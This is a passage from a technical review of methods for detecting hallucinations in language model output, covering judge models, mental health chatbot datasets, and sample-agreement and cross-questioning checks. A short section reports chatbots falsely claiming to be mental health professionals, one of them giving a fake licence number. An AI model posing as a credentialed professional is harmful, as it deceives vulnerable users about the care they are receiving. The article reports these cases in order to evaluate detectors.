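| GPT-4 Turbo | Direct | 23.3% | 86.8% | 36.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Step by step | 58.4% | 84.9% | 69.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Direct | 52.4% | 84.8% | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Step by step | 68.5% | 89.2% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

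GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned first. Its stored knowledge was the same in both cases, so it left much of that knowledge unused when it answered directly.

With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached an F1 of 68.7%, only slightly above the 66.7% for flagging every sentence. Accuracy is more informative here. The model scored 73.5%, compared with 50% for flagging every sentence, so it did tell many true and false sentences apart.

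The high precision partly reflects the even split between true and false sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged about 4% of true sentences when it answered directly and about 11% when it reasoned, as calculated from the published figures. If only 15% of sentences were false, precision with reasoning would be about 48%, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

Recall also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning caught over 80% of the false sentences in areas such as geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. The low recall on people is a problem for checking generated biographies, which make up several of the datasets in this field.

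Popularity seems to explain part of the variation. Kadotani and colleagues measured a triple's popularity by adding up the Wikipedia page views of its head and tail. They sorted the triples into 20 groups by popularity and compared average recall across the groups. The rank correlation was 0.574 (p = 0.008), so the model generally caught more errors about popular subjects. Averaging over groups smooths out a lot of variation, so the link for individual triples is probably weaker. Even so, one would expect this pattern if the judge depends on memory. The pattern is a problem because models are more likely to make things up about obscure subjects.

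The main weakness of the experiment is that the false sentences were deliberate. The model had the true sentence in its context when it wrote the false one. An ordinary hallucination often occurs because the model hasn't learned the answer, and that gap would also make the error harder to detect later.

Kadotani and colleagues tried to address this by hiding the altered word and asking the model to fill it in. Its guess matched the planted error 3.17% of the time, against about 0.78% by chance. This suggests the planted errors are somewhat like those the model would make on its own, but with a match rate of only 3%, natural errors could easily differ and perhaps be harder to detect. The models are also old. Current ones know more and often reason before they answer, so they would probably score higher on the same test.

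### Asking a model about its own answers

Obeso and colleagues tested the more natural case, in which a model judges errors it was not asked to make. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered a question and then, in the same conversation, had to judge whether a particular sentence in the answer contained a hallucination. The model could see its whole answer, so it had the context to resolve pronouns and references to earlier sentences.

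This worked fairly well on short answers to trivia questions, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.89. On long answers, the AUCs were between 0.58 and 0.68, much closer to guessing. The larger model did substantially better than the smaller one, which fits the idea that self-evaluation improves with knowledge, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

The long-answer test was probably easier than real use because Obeso and colleagues kept only sentences whose labelled entities were all supported or all hallucinated. They left out mixed sentences, such as one that names Varnholt's prize correctly but gets the year wrong. Mixed sentences are common in practice, and a judge could easily approve one because most of it is right.

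Poor prompt wording probably doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers tried many prompts and reported the format that worked best. They also fine-tuned the models on labelled examples of the same task, which improved the results only marginally. They acknowledge that other training data, such as examples with written reasoning, might have helped more. The models may still have had the relevant information, since probes trained on internal activations did much better on the same kind of text.

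Asking about single spans worked significantly worse than asking about whole sentences. One likely reason is that a sentence states a claim in full, while a span often doesn't. To decide whether "1984" is a hallucination, a judge must first work out what the text says happened in 1984, which may be several things.

### Whether narrower questions help

Hussain and colleagues argue that a judge model answers narrow questions more reliably than it gives a general verdict. A judge asked whether a reply contains a hallucination must also decide what counts as one and how much each problem matters. They instead ask the judge about separate features, such as fabricated entities, contradictions and hedging, and use a classifier trained on human labels to weight the answers. They compare this to step-by-step reasoning, which also divides a hard task into easier ones.

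In their example, the judge rates hedging language from 1 to 10, which it can do by looking for words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the text. But nothing in the reply shows whether Anxiolyze-500 exists, so the argument is stronger for hedging than for fabrication. In their tests, the entity score alone was a poor predictor of human labels.

Kale and Alfeo provide more direct evidence for narrow questions by comparing several detection methods with and without a step that splits the answer into triples. In one method, the model states its confidence in the whole answer or in each triple. In another, it writes a question about the answer or triple, answers it, and rates how well the new answer agrees with the original. For (Ilse Varnholt, comes from, Utrecht), it might ask where Varnholt comes from. If it answered "Leiden", the triple would get a low score. This method can catch a wrong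 but plausible town that a plausibility rating might miss, because the model has to name the town itself.

In several comparisons with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using triples raised F1 by up to 20.4% in relative terms. Each method used the threshold that gave it the highest score on the test data. One of the two datasets also contains errors edited into the text under a human expert's supervision, so it doesn't purely test self-detection. The comparison is still more informative than one between different systems, because the base model was the same with and without triples.

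This seems to conflict with Obeso and colleagues' finding that sentences work better than spans, but a triple can be a complete claim even though it is shorter than a sentence. For example, (Ilse Varnholt, year of joining, 1984) can be true or false, unlike the span "1984". The best unit for a judge may be the smallest complete claim, though none of these studies compared triples, sentences and spans on the same data.

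One objection to narrow questions is that they draw on the same memory as general ones. If a judge has no information about Officer Sanchez, dividing the question into three checks doesn't add any. And if the judge is the model that wrote the text, it may repeat the false information that caused the error, however the question is worded.

The T-REx results support part of this objection. Reasoning step by step more than doubled the recall of GPT-3.5 Turbo without adding any knowledge, so the way of asking matters, but recall remained lower for obscure subjects. Narrow questions can help a judge use what it knows, so they should help most with errors about well-known people and places. If the subject is a new drug, a local police officer or a minor cellist, the judge may only be able to guess at the answers to more detailed questions.

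## A direct test on mental health chatbot replies

Hussain and colleagues tested their narrow questions on replies from mental health chatbots. Their trained classifiers did better than chance on two datasets, but the entity score contributed less than a reader would expect from the headline figures.

### The replies and their labels

The main dataset contains 4,418 pairs of a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply, and 87 of the replies (1.97%) are labelled as hallucinated. Three annotators from different groups, such as clinicians, healthcare administrators, patients and caregivers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The second dataset contains 994 public pairs from the data-sharing site Kaggle, with 243 hallucinated replies (24%). Hussain and colleagues don't state who labelled it.

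Hallucination rates depend heavily on the prompts and on how hallucination is defined. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, by an overlapping team (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), reports hallucinations in 6.5% of 2,075 replies from Llama 3.3. Both clinically incorrect statements and fabricated medical resources counted as hallucinations. The rate was 10.9% for questions about specific medications, but zero for 98 administrative and legal questions.

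Three annotators can also all miss the same error. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of chatbot replies about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, individual annotators caught only about 20% of the errors in the final reference labels, which medical experts or fact-checkers had reviewed. If three such annotators worked independently, about half of the errors would be missed by all three (0.8³ = 0.51). A senior expert who only settles disagreements would never see those replies. The loss may be smaller in the mental health data, because that study's reviewers also counted some citation errors and missing information. Still, the 87 hallucinations labelled in the mental health data are probably the more noticeable ones.

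### What the classifiers achieved

Hussain and colleagues tried eight types of classifier. Besides the entity and relation scores, the classifiers used ratings for contradictions, factual accuracy, hedging, relevance and professional tone. They also used a judge model's general scores for hallucination and for omission, which means leaving out something important, such as a crisis hotline.

They trained and tested the classifiers on balanced samples. The sample from the main dataset contained the 87 hallucinated replies and 87 others, so each of the five rounds of testing used only about 35 replies.

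| Method | Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with all ratings | Main | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.717 |
| Classifier with simple text statistics | Main | 0.672 | 0.691 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| Flag everything | Any balanced set | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Classifier with all ratings | Kaggle | 0.854 | 0.877 | 0.823 | 0.849 |

Hussain and colleagues say the 0.717 was obtained under realistic class imbalance, but the accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a roughly even class split. At the natural rate of 1.97%, precision would be far lower.

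The second row is the most useful comparison. Its method uses 29 statistics, such as reply length, punctuation and the number of hedging words, and no language model. Its F1 is slightly below that of flagging everything, but its accuracy of 0.672 shows that it learned something. The full set of ratings raises accuracy by 0.079, or about 14 more replies classified correctly out of 174.

That gain is uncertain because the results varied a lot between rounds. In Hussain and colleagues' detailed results for the main dataset, the standard deviation of F1 is above 0.05 for 14 of the 18 combinations of language model and classifier, and it is 0.132 for the best combination. Yet they cite standard deviations below 0.02 as evidence against overfitting.

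Text statistics can predict hallucinations without information about what is true. Ni and colleagues found that prompts that led to hallucinations were longer and harder to read than closely matched prompts that didn't. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that answer length was the strongest signal on one set of reading questions, where correct answers are short, but they caution that this may reflect the task's format. Hussain and colleagues report no text-statistics result for the Kaggle data, so style could account for much of the 0.849 there.

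They also compare the classifier with people. They recruited 233 annotators, removed those with an F1 below 0.2 and kept 55. The average F1 was 0.667 for the general public, 0.623 for patients, 0.556 for care partners, 0.426 for licensed providers and 0.406 for researchers. The plain mean of the five groups is 0.536, and weighting each group by its size gives about 0.56. They suggest that direct experience of mental health problems helps people judge replies. But the general public scored highest, and some groups were very small, with only four care partners.

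Removing weak annotators raises the human average, but a difference in base rates may matter more. Some annotators scored zero because their samples contained no hallucinations. The chance that a sample of ten replies contains none is about 1 in 1,000 if the data is balanced, but 82% if the hallucination rate is 1.97%. The annotators therefore probably worked near the natural rate, where flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.04. An F1 of 0.536 under those conditions is a better result than 0.717 on balanced data, so the comparison doesn't show that the classifier matches human annotators.

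### Judge models scored on different data

The same problem affects the comparison with judge models. Hussain and colleagues report a recall of 15.4% and an accuracy of 93.6% for GPT-5, but the two figures can't both come from a balanced set. On balanced data, a detector with that recall would miss 84.6% of the hallucinated half, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 57.7%.

The actual share of hallucinated replies follows from the reported figures. Every error is either a missed hallucination or a false alarm, which gives:

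share hallucinated = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

| Method | Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Main | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | Main | 0.546 | 1.000 | 0.093 | 50% |
| GPT-5 judge | Main | 0.936 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 3.7% |
| o3 judge | Main | 0.943 | 0.107 | 0.076 | 3.7% |
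| Trained classifier | Kaggle | 0.854 | 0.877 | 0.823 | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | Kaggle | 0.759 | 0.800 | 0.016 | 24% |

The 47% is close enough to an even split, since the published figures are averages over several rounds. The 3.7% for GPT-5 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, matches the 3.68% positive rate in a companion dataset that Hussain and colleagues built for omissions, but it doesn't fit the balanced sample or the full dataset. They may have scored these two judges on the wrong data, though the match could be a coincidence.

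Correcting for the base rate closes only part of the gap. If both models kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on balanced data, GPT-5's F1 would rise from about 0.15 to 0.26 and o3's from about 0.09 to 0.14. Their main weakness is low recall, which doesn't depend on the base rate.

Their low precision is harder to interpret, because some of the false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. A GPT-5 judge's precision was 2% when Cecil and Freedman scored it only on passages where all the first annotators agreed, and 90% after experts or fact-checkers had reviewed the disputed passages. The 90% figure somewhat overstates the judge's quality, because its own flags helped decide which passages were reviewed, and the reviewers saw its comments. Missing labels matter less for the balanced test. Even if the annotators missed as many hallucinations as they found, only about two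 of the 87 supposedly genuine replies would be mislabelled.

On the balanced sample, GPT-4o-mini caught about 8 of the 87 hallucinations with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.169. That F1 partly reflects the choice of threshold. Hussain and colleagues tried thresholds from 2 to 9 on the ten-point scale and found that 2 worked best, but a threshold low enough to flag every reply would have scored 0.667. The judge was clearly too generous, which fits Badawi's (2026) finding in *When Can We Trust* that judge models systematically rate mental health replies higher than human experts do.

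The fairest comparison with GPT-5 comes from a separate experiment on a balanced set of 486 replies, apparently the Kaggle data. GPT-5's F1 was 0.230 with no worked examples in the prompt and 0.516 with eight, the most that Hussain and colleagues tried. The classifier's F1 was much higher, at 0.849, but it was trained on hundreds of examples, and GPT-5's score rose with each pair added to the prompt.

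### The entity score against the general judge score

Hussain and colleagues also trained classifiers on one score at a time. They report that the entity score outperforms the judge's general hallucination score by nearly 20% on F1, and take this as evidence that checking entities gives a stronger signal than asking for a general verdict. However, the general score does better on their other measures.

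| Score used alone | F1 | AUC | AUC-PR | Accuracy | Hallucinated replies flagged | Genuine replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity score | 0.581 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.523 | about 66% | about 62% |
| General judge score | 0.484 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.633 | about 34% | about 8% |
| Flag everything | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns follow from the F1 and accuracy on balanced data. They are approximate because the published figures are averages over several classifiers.

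With the entity score, the classifiers flagged nearly two-thirds of all replies and were almost as likely to flag a genuine reply as a hallucinated one. Flagging the same number of replies at random would give an F1 of about 0.56, barely below the entity score's 0.581. With the general judge score, the classifiers missed about two-thirds of the hallucinations, which lowered their F1, but about four in five of their flags were correct.

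Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed why heavy flagging can raise F1. When a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. On balanced data, a classifier with no information gives every reply a probability of 0.5. Its highest F1 is 0.667, so the best threshold is 0.333 and it flags every reply. A weak score can therefore get a higher F1 than a better one if its classifier flags more.

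In Hussain and colleagues' published results, the general judge score has the highest AUC of the five individual scores, at 0.644. They rank the relevance score first, but its AUC is 0.616.

The entity score is probably weak partly because a comforting reply to an anxious user may name no drug, person or study, leaving nothing to rate. Hussain and colleagues don't break the hallucinations down by type, so their results don't show how well the score works on replies that do contain an invented drug such as Anxiolyze-500. It might do better on biographies or legal briefs, which contain many names.

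### Three chatbots that claimed to be professionals

The published examples all contain the same false relation, in which a chatbot poses as a mental health professional. The classifier gave a hallucination probability of 0.79 for the reply about transcranial magnetic stimulation and 1.0 for the reply that claimed past clients. The judge scored both replies 2 out of 10, which was also its best threshold, so it flagged them too if a score equal to the threshold counts.

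The third user was in existential distress. The chatbot suggested talking to a trusted friend, a family member or a "mental health professional (like me)". The classifier gave this reply a 0.0005 probability of hallucination.

A working relation check should treat these cases much alike, because the false claim is nearly the same in each. Hussain and colleagues attribute the first detection to hedging combined with markers of certainty, and the miss to a low judge score and the extra hedging that a sensitive subject brings. If they are right, the classifier responded largely to the tone around the claim. They don't give the entity or relation scores for any of the three replies, so the relation check may also have contributed. In the third reply, extraction may have failed first, because the whole claim depends on two words in brackets.

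Such claims also occur outside test sets. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to chatbot characters, alleging that some of the characters posed as licensed medical professionals. According to PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026), one posed as a psychiatrist and gave a fake state licence number. A plausibility check could flag the claim to be licensed, because a chatbot can't hold a licence, but it would have much more trouble detecting the fake number, which could look ordinary.

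### Fabrication scores alongside other features

A score that is weak alone can still help when combined with others. For example, an unfamiliar name might be a useful warning in a reply that states everything very confidently, but mean little in one that names many local clinics. Hussain and colleagues measured such contributions by removing one feature at a time from the full model.

| Feature removed, main dataset | AUC | Feature removed, Kaggle | AUC |
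|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | None | 0.913 |
| General omission score | 0.585 | General omission score | 0.897 |
| General hallucination score | 0.621 | General hallucination score | 0.901 |
| Emotional tone | 0.632 | Epistemic stance (commitment to what is stated) | 0.902 |
| Professional tone | 0.646 | Emotional tone | 0.902 |
| Relation score | 0.647 | Entity score | 0.904 |

The best evidence for the fabrication scores is that removing the relation score lowers AUC by 0.061 on the main dataset, and that the entity score is among the five most important features on the Kaggle data, though its effect there is only 0.009. The 0.061 drop is uncertain, because an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 87 replies of each kind. The five drops on the main dataset also add up to 0.409, almost twice the full model's margin over guessing. This could happen if some features work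 only in combination, but it could also be noise from retraining on so few replies.

The two general judge scores are the most important features on both datasets. Hussain and colleagues nevertheless argue that their specific ratings provide most of the signal, because a model without the general scores achieves 84.8% of the full model's F1. The full model's F1 is 0.598, and flagging everything would achieve about 95% of that. An AUC for the reduced model would have been more informative.

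Two other designs in the study did slightly better than the main one without using an entity or relation score. In one, Llama 3.3 70B gave a single probability that the reply contained a hallucination, and a classifier that combined this with the reply's length reached an F1 of 0.727 and an AUC of 0.800. In the other, three models rated each reply on six qualities, including whether the chatbot posed as a therapist. A classifier trained on these ratings had an F1 of 0.729, compared with 0.370 for a majority vote of the models. These results suggest that training on labelled replies matters more than splitting the question into entities and relations.

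Pawar and colleagues found a similar benefit from training classifiers on different evidence, a combination of sample agreement and token probabilities. One type of classifier had the best or joint-best AUC in 11 of 26 pairings of a dataset with a language model, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. No method was best in every pairing, and the trained ones needed labelled examples from the same kind of task. Hussain and colleagues also trained and tested within each dataset, so a service using their classifier would probably have to label its own replies first.

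With such labels, the relation score is worth including, and the entity score can be added without another model call because the same call produces both. These results don't justify warning users based on the entity score alone, since in this test it flagged genuine replies almost as often as hallucinated ones.

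## Agreement across repeated answers

Sample agreement checks a claim by having the model that wrote the text answer the same prompt again and comparing the answers. If the model has learned that Ilse Varnholt comes from Utrecht, ten biographies of her should all give Utrecht. If it hasn't, it may write Leiden in one and Haarlem in another. Like a judge model, which rates a claim from memory, sample agreement works with any chatbot, but it requires generating extra answers.

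Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced this approach for general chatbot text in *SelfCheckGPT*. In their example, a model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". Many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so the model may generate a different one each time.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly biographies, and then 20 more versions of each at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

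SelfCheckGPT tests five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples. In the most accurate one, a language model answers whether each sample, taken separately, supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. This method reached an AUC-PR of 0.934 for finding false sentences, compared with 0.730 for guessing and 0.875 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

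A version that needs much less computation finds the sentence's rarest word across all the answers, and it still reached 0.856. This makes sense if the samples vary most in their invented names and dates. Fewer samples also work fairly well. With four instead of 20, the correlation between the detector's passage-level scores and human ratings fell only from 0.783 to 0.765.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The AUC-PR hardly changed, at 0.936. Using the real article raised the AUC-PR from 0.532 to 0.653 on the harder task of finding entirely fabricated sentences in passages that were not wholly fabricated. Repeated answers were therefore a good substitute for a source when most sentences were wrong, but a weaker one when the detector had to find the worst sentences in a mixed text.

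These conditions were favourable in that the subjects came from the longest fifth of the dataset's Wikipedia articles, which excluded very obscure people.

### Counting triples across samples

A sentence can contain both true and false claims, so Sawczyn and colleagues score each triple separately. Their simplest fabrication score is one minus the share of samples that contain the triple:

fabrication score = 1 − (samples containing the triple / all samples)

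Take the sentence about Varnholt's prize, and suppose the model writes five more biographies.

| Triple | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ilse Varnholt, won, Corvelyn Prize) | Same | Same | Same | Same | Not mentioned | 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 |
| (Ilse Varnholt, year of prize, 1990) | Same | 1987 | 1993 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 |
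| (Ilse Varnholt, recorded, Kodály's solo sonata) | Same | Same | Not mentioned | Same | Same | 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 |

The mean of the three scores is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.8. Taking the maximum worked better than taking the mean for every variant Sawczyn and colleagues tested, on both datasets.

An omission raises a triple's frequency score as much as a contradiction does. Sample 3, for example, raises the recording triple's score because it doesn't mention the recording. A true but minor detail, such as the number of concerts Varnholt played, could score 0.8 or more just because most short biographies leave it out.

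In two other variants, a language model reads either the triples extracted from each sample or the sample's full text, and judges whether it supports the triple being checked. The score is the share of "no" answers. This method can handle different wording and simple inference. If a sample said that Varnholt won the prize six years after joining the orchestra in 1984, the judge could infer that the win was in 1990. Omissions remain a problem, because a sample that doesn't mention the prize doesn't support the triple either.

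The judged variants also need far more model calls. For a typical biography with 20 samples, the frequency score needs about 30, compared with 160 for SelfCheckGPT, 470 for the variant that uses full texts and 490 for the one that uses triples. These counts exclude generating the 20 samples.

### Results on sentences and triples

The main test set is WikiBio, the collection of GPT-3 passages from the SelfCheckGPT study. Sawczyn and colleagues built a second test set, FavaMultiSamples, from 460 chatbot answers to more varied questions. The table gives AUC-PR, using the maximum as the sentence score.

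| Method | WikiBio, sentences | FavaMultiSamples, sentences | WikiBio, single triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the sampled texts | 0.9245 | 0.4280 | 0.9341 |
| Judge reads the sampled triples | 0.9182 | 0.4063 | 0.9225 |
| Frequency score | 0.8848 | 0.4852 | 0.8799 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.9360 | 0.4691 | 0.8618 |
| Guessing | 0.7296 | 0.2170 | about 0.67 |

Splitting the text into triples does not clearly improve sentence-level detection. SelfCheckGPT does slightly better on WikiBio, and only the frequency score beats it on FavaMultiSamples.

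Even that win is doubtful, because when the task is to find the true sentences in FavaMultiSamples, the frequency score has an AUC-PR of 0.802, barely above the 0.783 for guessing, while SelfCheckGPT reaches 0.884. Tied scores might explain the difference. Sawczyn and colleagues warn that a classifier giving every sentence the same score can get a high AUC-PR. This happens when software joins the points of the curve with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1. On FavaMultiSamples, a constant score would then get (1 + 0.217) / 2 = 0.61 for finding false sentences, more than any method in the table. With 20 samples, the frequency score can take only 21 values, so it produces many ties. Ties would also help explain why results on this dataset got worse as the number of samples grew.

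The case for checking triples is stronger when the aim is to find the false claim within a sentence. SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so each triple gets the score of its sentence, or the average if it appears in several. At the thresholds Sawczyn and colleagues chose, SelfCheckGPT and the variant of the triple method that reads full texts each flagged about 95% of the false triples. SelfCheckGPT also flagged 68% of the true ones, compared with 47% for the triple method. That is an improvement, but a reader would still see warnings on nearly half of the true claims.

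Sawczyn and colleagues then tested whether more precise flags help a model correct its text. GPT-4o rewrote the WikiBio passages from memory, with no list of errors, a list of suspect sentences or a list of suspect triples. The lists didn't supply the correct facts. GPT-4o, prompted separately, checked the rewrites against Wikipedia. The share of factual sentences was 23% with no list, 25% with the list of sentences and 31% with the list of triples. Sawczyn and colleagues describe the last result as a 35.5% increase over no list, but it amounts to about eight more factual sentences in every hundred, and 64% of all sentences were still false.

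### Graphs and reverse checks

Simple counting has two problems that Fang and colleagues try to solve. A triple can be true on its own but false in context, and some samples don't mention it at all. The researchers have ChatGPT write ten more versions of a text, extract triples from each version and join them into a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as links.

Each entity starts as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A neural network then updates the vector using the entity's neighbours:

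new vector = σ(W₀ × old vector + sum over neighbours of (1/c) × Wᵣ × neighbour's vector)

W₀ and Wᵣ are tables of weights, with a separate Wᵣ for each relation type. The constant *c* keeps entities with many neighbours from getting very large values, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. After two rounds of updates, the vector for "Nobel Prize" depends partly on what else the text links to Einstein. It can therefore differ between a text that credits relativity and one that credits the photoelectric effect, even if both contain (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize).

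The method next compares the original triples with those in each sample. If two triples match on head and relation and their tails have similar vectors, the original triple gains a point. It loses a point if a similar tail appears in a triple with a different head or relation, since the text may have attached the right name to the wrong fact. The points from all ten samples make up the agreement score.

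A triple that no sample mentions tends to score near zero, which says little either way. Fang and colleagues therefore add three reverse checks, each of which hides one part of the triple and tests whether a model can restore it:

- **Head:** The model answers a question such as "Which Dutch cellist from Utrecht won the Corvelyn Prize?" The question includes other well-supported facts to narrow down the possible answers.
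- **Relation:** The model fills in the missing link between Varnholt and the prize.
- **Tail:** The model picks the true version from a list in which other prizes replace the Corvelyn Prize.

Each check gives the share of attempts that restored the original triple. The final score is a weighted sum of these three shares and the agreement score. A high final score means the triple is probably true.

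On 300 articles written by ChatGPT, the method reached an F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.523 for the best alternative. Its F1 on WikiBio was 0.907, but 226 of the 238 passages there count as hallucinated, so flagging every passage would score 0.974. Fang and colleagues also tested the method on a more balanced subset of 60 passages, 12 of them factual. It classified 51 correctly, three more than flagging every passage would.

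Most of the benefit on the ChatGPT articles came from the reverse checks. Removing them lowered F1 from 0.554 to 0.381, while removing the graph comparison lowered it only to 0.540.

Sawczyn and colleagues refuse to compare the two methods because, they say, Fang and colleagues tuned six settings on the same data they used for evaluation. The six are probably the two similarity thresholds and the four weights in the final sum. Such tuning can overfit a small test set, and the lead of 0.031 on the ChatGPT articles is small enough for that to matter.

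Fang and colleagues also picked the final cut-off for several competing methods to give the best result on each dataset. This makes the cut-offs fairer but doesn't compensate for the other six settings. Sawczyn and colleagues also used test data to choose the cut-offs for their correction experiment, although their AUC-PR figures don't depend on a cut-off.

### Cross-questioning

Reverse checks are a form of cross-questioning, which tests a claim with new questions instead of repeating the original prompt. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used cross-questioning on invented books and papers. They asked each of six models for 1,000 computer science titles, then labeled each title real or invented by searching for it on Bing. By this measure, 47% of GPT-4's titles didn't exist.

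The detector itself used no search. The direct version prompted the model ten times to say whether a title existed and took the share of "yes" answers. The indirect version prompted it for the title's authors in three separate sessions, then had the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, where witnesses questioned separately can more easily agree on a yes-or-no answer than on an invented description.

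The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. For GPT-4 the two approaches were about equal, with an AUC of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one. Combining both approaches gave the best result for every model, so they seem to catch partly different fabrications.

Indirect questions fail when an invented title resembles a real title the model has learned. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it gave the same authors, Hillier and Lieberman, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Indirect questions also make a real paper look invented when a model has learned its title but not its authors.

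Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) present MetaQA in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*. The system has the model write several paraphrases and several negations of its answer, then verify each one separately. For the claim that baseball is Japan's most popular sport, a paraphrase should get a "yes" and a negation a "no". An expected reply scores 0, a "not sure" scores 0.5 and an unexpected reply scores 1. The fabrication score is the average.

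In one legal example, repeated sampling mostly reproduced the same wrong answer, and SelfCheckGPT scored it only 0.1. MetaQA scored it 1.0 because the model rejected every paraphrase of its own answer. Across three question sets, MetaQA's average F1 with GPT-4o was 0.584, against 0.403 for SelfCheckGPT.

The comparison may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues state that they used a temperature of 0.1 in all experiments, but also that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. Manakul and colleagues used 1.0. At 0.1, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so SelfCheckGPT has little disagreement to detect. Some of MetaQA's F1 scores are also less impressive than they look. With GPT-3.5 on one set, MetaQA scored 0.717, but 55% of the answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have scored 0.710.

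Rewording helps when a model's answer depends on how the question is worded. But if the model has learned a false claim thoroughly, it should accept the paraphrases and reject the negations, so MetaQA would give the claim a score near 0.

### When a model repeats its mistakes

All these methods assume that invented details vary from one answer to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that stay the same. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Errors that sampling misses therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

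They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers spread. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The definition of self-consistent errors almost guarantees the second result, because errors on which the samples all agree will look at least as reliable as correct answers. It would be more useful to know how often such errors occur.

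In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 questions. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers counted an error as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. Confident errors made up at most 0.5% of the base models' answers, but 2.5% to 9.3% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to these questions, 68.4% of the confident errors recurred as the same wrong entity every time.

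Confident errors were only about 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors, as calculated from the published counts, so the two-thirds figure for stable errors doesn't apply to all hallucinations. Huang and colleagues also report that the AUC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. That drop is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' results on inconsistent errors unless the AUCs mainly cover confident answers. Both studies sampled at lower temperatures (0.7 and 0.5) than SelfCheckGPT does, which makes repeated errors more likely.

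The confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives a medical example of the same effect of instruction tuning. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B made the same error on a multiple-choice question. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base model's answer changed, while the tuned model kept giving the same wrong one.

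High agreement can also be a poor guide to correctness on hard reasoning questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 sampled answers, 50 for each question in each run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases.

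However, a model can easily repeat a mistake when there are only four options, and Ding's other test suggests that this weakens the link between agreement and correctness. On competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the rank correlation between the two was 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. Names and dates also have many possible wrong values, so agreement should be more informative about them than about multiple-choice answers. It is probably less informative about relations with few plausible values, such as a person's nationality.

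Better training might reduce confident errors. Huang and colleagues modified preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to limit how strongly the model can favour one answer over another. In Mistral 7B, this cut confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with the standard method. Developers can use this method when training a model, but it doesn't help someone checking text from an existing chatbot.

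### Asking a second model

A checker can compare a model's answers with those of another model, which may not have learned the same mistake. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how well errors could be detected from the agreement among one model's answers alone. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to make the best possible use of that agreement, and the best existing methods already performed almost as well. Adding a second model's answers raised the estimated limit, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

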